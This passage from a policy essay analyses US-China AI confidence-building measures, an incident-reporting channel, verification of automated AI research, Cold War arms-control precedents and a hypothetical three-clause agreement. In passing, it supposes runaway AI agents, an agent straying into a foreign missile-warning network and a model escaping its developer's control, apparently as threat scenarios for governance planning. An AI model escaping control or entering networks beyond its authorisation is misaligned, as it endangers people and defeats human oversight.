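The choice of officials also matters. Bessent and He are responsible for economic policy and do not command armed forces. They could deal with a company's runaway agent, but military officers would have to handle a naval drone that fired on a ship. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch when the two countries discussed military AI in Geneva in May 2024, because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials.

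### What confidence-building can achieve

Because the September steps limit nothing, Lonergan prefers to judge them as confidence-building measures. By that standard, they could succeed by making an accidental war less likely, even if they don't slow AI at all. Lonergan argues that both countries want the military advantages of AI, so neither will readily accept restraint, but both also fear that AI will cause a miscalculation. Confidence-building can reduce that fear while they continue to compete.

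Lonergan draws on Cold War precedents. The best known is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. In 1972 the two navies agreed on rules and signals for ships that met at sea, and they held regular meetings to discuss incidents. These agreements helped each side tell an accident from an attack and gave officers a routine way to complain, without removing any weapons.

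AI incidents would be harder to handle than naval ones. A captain can see which navy's ship has come too close, but a hospital whose computers fail may not know that an AI agent was involved, let alone whose it was. The country that lost control of the agent would often have to be the first to report the incident, which would be embarrassing and might reveal a secret project. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful in tense periods, but only if it protects sensitive information.

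The two governments may also worry about different things. Lonergan notes that China regards AI as a risk to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international security. Chinese officials might therefore want to discuss a model that spreads political criticism, which American officials would not consider an incident.

Confidence-building measures have become popular partly because they are easy to adopt. Lawfare observes that governments are turning to non-binding measures as treaties become harder to conclude, and that in the United States such measures do not need Congress's approval. But a later president can drop them just as easily. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who used to work for the National Security Council, said the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could bear.

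### Preparing for limits on automated research

The dialogue could also prepare for firmer agreements. The Institute for Progress (IFP), the American think tank that published the 23 recommendations by Fist, Khan and colleagues, wants the United States to use the dialogue to discuss AI systems that do AI research.

IFP suggests that the governments could develop common guidelines for managing the risks of automated research. As a precedent, it points out that American and Chinese companies both signed voluntary safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. IFP also suggests that the governments could begin to discuss which verification technologies they would use and where, including whether the two countries would audit each other or ask a third party to do it.

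The guidelines might follow IFP's conditional version of pacing. Experts would specify in advance which kinds of automated research were too dangerous. A company that crossed one of these thresholds would have a reason to move researchers and chips to safety work or to new applications of existing models. Until then, nobody would have to slow down. This could appeal to people who disagree about how dangerous automated research will become, since those who expect little danger should also expect that companies will never reach the thresholds.

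China would have a selfish reason to take part. IFP thinks that training efficiency may be rising at least tenfold a year, which would soon put any dangerous ability within reach of Chinese companies. But verification would have to extend beyond the two countries' borders, because developers in both use computing power abroad. According to the White House, the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand.

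IFP's other recommendations may make cooperation harder. They include tighter export controls, which IFP thinks could raise America's advantage in computing power from about tenfold to well over a hundredfold. In the best case, these controls and other measures might extend America's lead in AI models from about eight months to more than two years. IFP argues that a longer lead would give the United States more time to manage risks and more leverage in negotiations. Beijing has already dismissed a similar combination proposed by Amodei as a "Cold War playbook", so it might see the verification talks as part of the same effort to hold China back. Tsinghua CISS notes that China has not published a clear agenda for the dialogue, which leaves the Americans to shape much of it.

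Still, the talks would cost little, and the two governments would need their results before they could agree on any limit.

### Do small agreements lead to larger ones?

Some people value narrow agreements mainly for what might follow them. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a "habit of talking" before an emergency. Officials who have handled ten minor incidents together will know whom to call about a major one. Opponents fear that a narrow agreement will make the public think the problem is under control and use up leaders' willingness to do more.

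The partial test ban of 1963 is a good example for the first side. Common Dreams' *Toward Dialogue and Survival in a Perilous Time* describes it as the foundation for the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the later limits on missiles. This is plausible, though fear after the Cuban missile crisis could have led to all of these agreements without the first causing the rest. The test ban also gives the opponents some support. It ended most of the radioactive fallout that had alarmed the public, but the superpowers kept testing underground for decades. States did not finish negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests until 1996, and it has still not entered into force.

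The history of nuclear weapons in space fits the opponents' case better. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbade states from placing nuclear weapons "in orbit". *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, describes how the Soviet Union exploited this wording by developing a missile that would enter an orbital path but come down on its target before completing a full circle. The weapon was never technically in orbit, and it could avoid American missile-detection radars, so the United States had to extend its warning systems.

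The Soviet Union accepted a ban on such missiles in 1979, in the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty, but the US Senate never ratified it. President Carter asked the Senate to set the treaty aside after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, according to Fakti.bg's *November 17, 1969*, although both countries said they would observe its limits until the end of 1985. The matter therefore remained unsettled for at least twelve years after 1967. The 1967 treaty did no obvious harm, however, since without it the Soviet Union could have built the same missile and also kept bombs permanently in orbit.

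AI already has a similar case in the 2024 Biden–Xi statement, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to The Straits Times, Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute called the statement an important point of agreement in February 2026, but wrote that both countries showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems.

A simple calculation helps to show when the opponents' worry should decide the matter. A narrow agreement is worth having if:

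n > q × W

Here n is the danger that the narrow agreement removes, W is the further danger that a wider one would remove, and q is how much the narrow agreement lowers the chance of getting the wider one. Suppose n is 5% of the total danger and W is 40%. The narrow agreement is then worthwhile unless it lowers the chance of the wider one by more than 12.5 percentage points. If that chance starts at 10%, the narrow agreement is worth signing even if it reduces the chance to zero.

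The numbers are invented, but Washington's current hostility to limits suggests the chance of a wide agreement is low. The opponents' best reply is that n could be negative. If a pledge about launch decisions made governments feel safe enough to put unreliable AI into their warning systems, the pledge by itself could increase the danger.

Narrow agreements also differ in how much they create that a wider treaty could use. An incident channel needs trained staff, an agreed definition of an incident and laws that require companies to report incidents, whereas a one-sentence pledge produces none of these.

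### A combined agreement

Suppose the United States and China signed an agreement with three clauses.

- **Nuclear clause:** Only a person may order the use of nuclear weapons, and neither party shall let an AI agent enter the other's nuclear command networks.
- **Use clause:** Neither party's uncrewed weapons shall attack the other's forces unless a person has approved the specific target. Weapons may shoot down incoming missiles without approval.
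- **Notification duty:** Each party shall alert the other within an hour of learning that one of its AI systems has seriously harmed, or may seriously harm, the other. It shall also give 30 days' notice of any training run above 10^26 operations.

The nuclear clause would change little about launch procedures, since both governments say that people already control them. It would change cyber operations more, because officers would have to confine each agent to networks that a person had named. The use clause would require navies and air forces to rewrite their orders and record approvals. It protects only the other party's forces, so both countries could still use autonomous weapons in other wars. This makes the clause easier to accept but leaves civilians elsewhere unprotected.

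The notification duty would take the most work to set up. Each government would have to pass reporting laws for companies, staff the channel day and night, and connect it to military commanders as well as economic officials.

| What goes wrong | How another clause would help | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| An American agent strays into a Chinese missile-warning network | Washington must tell Beijing about it | Beijing may not believe that nobody ordered it |
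| A Chinese naval drone fires on an American ship without approval | Beijing must report the fault, and only a person can order a nuclear response | The United States may retaliate with conventional weapons |
| A company hides an escaped agent from its government | People must still approve any drone attack or nuclear launch made in response | They decide without knowing that it was an accident |
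| A company announces and trains a far more capable model | The other two clauses restrict how armed forces may use it | The model may escape its developer's control |

An hour is too long for some of these cases. A leader who thinks missiles are on the way has only minutes to respond, and the hour begins only when the responsible government learns what its system has done. Negotiators could add a duty to send a first alert immediately and details later.

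A government could also abuse the duty by attacking deliberately and then reporting an accident, hoping to delay retaliation. The other side would need evidence before believing the report, such as proof that the sender had shut the agent down. In a war, all three clauses might fail at once, because a government that had stopped asking for human approval would be unlikely to report its own violations.

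Even in peacetime, the agreement would not cover a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The developer would not have to notify anyone, and the other country might first hear of the model when it caused an incident.
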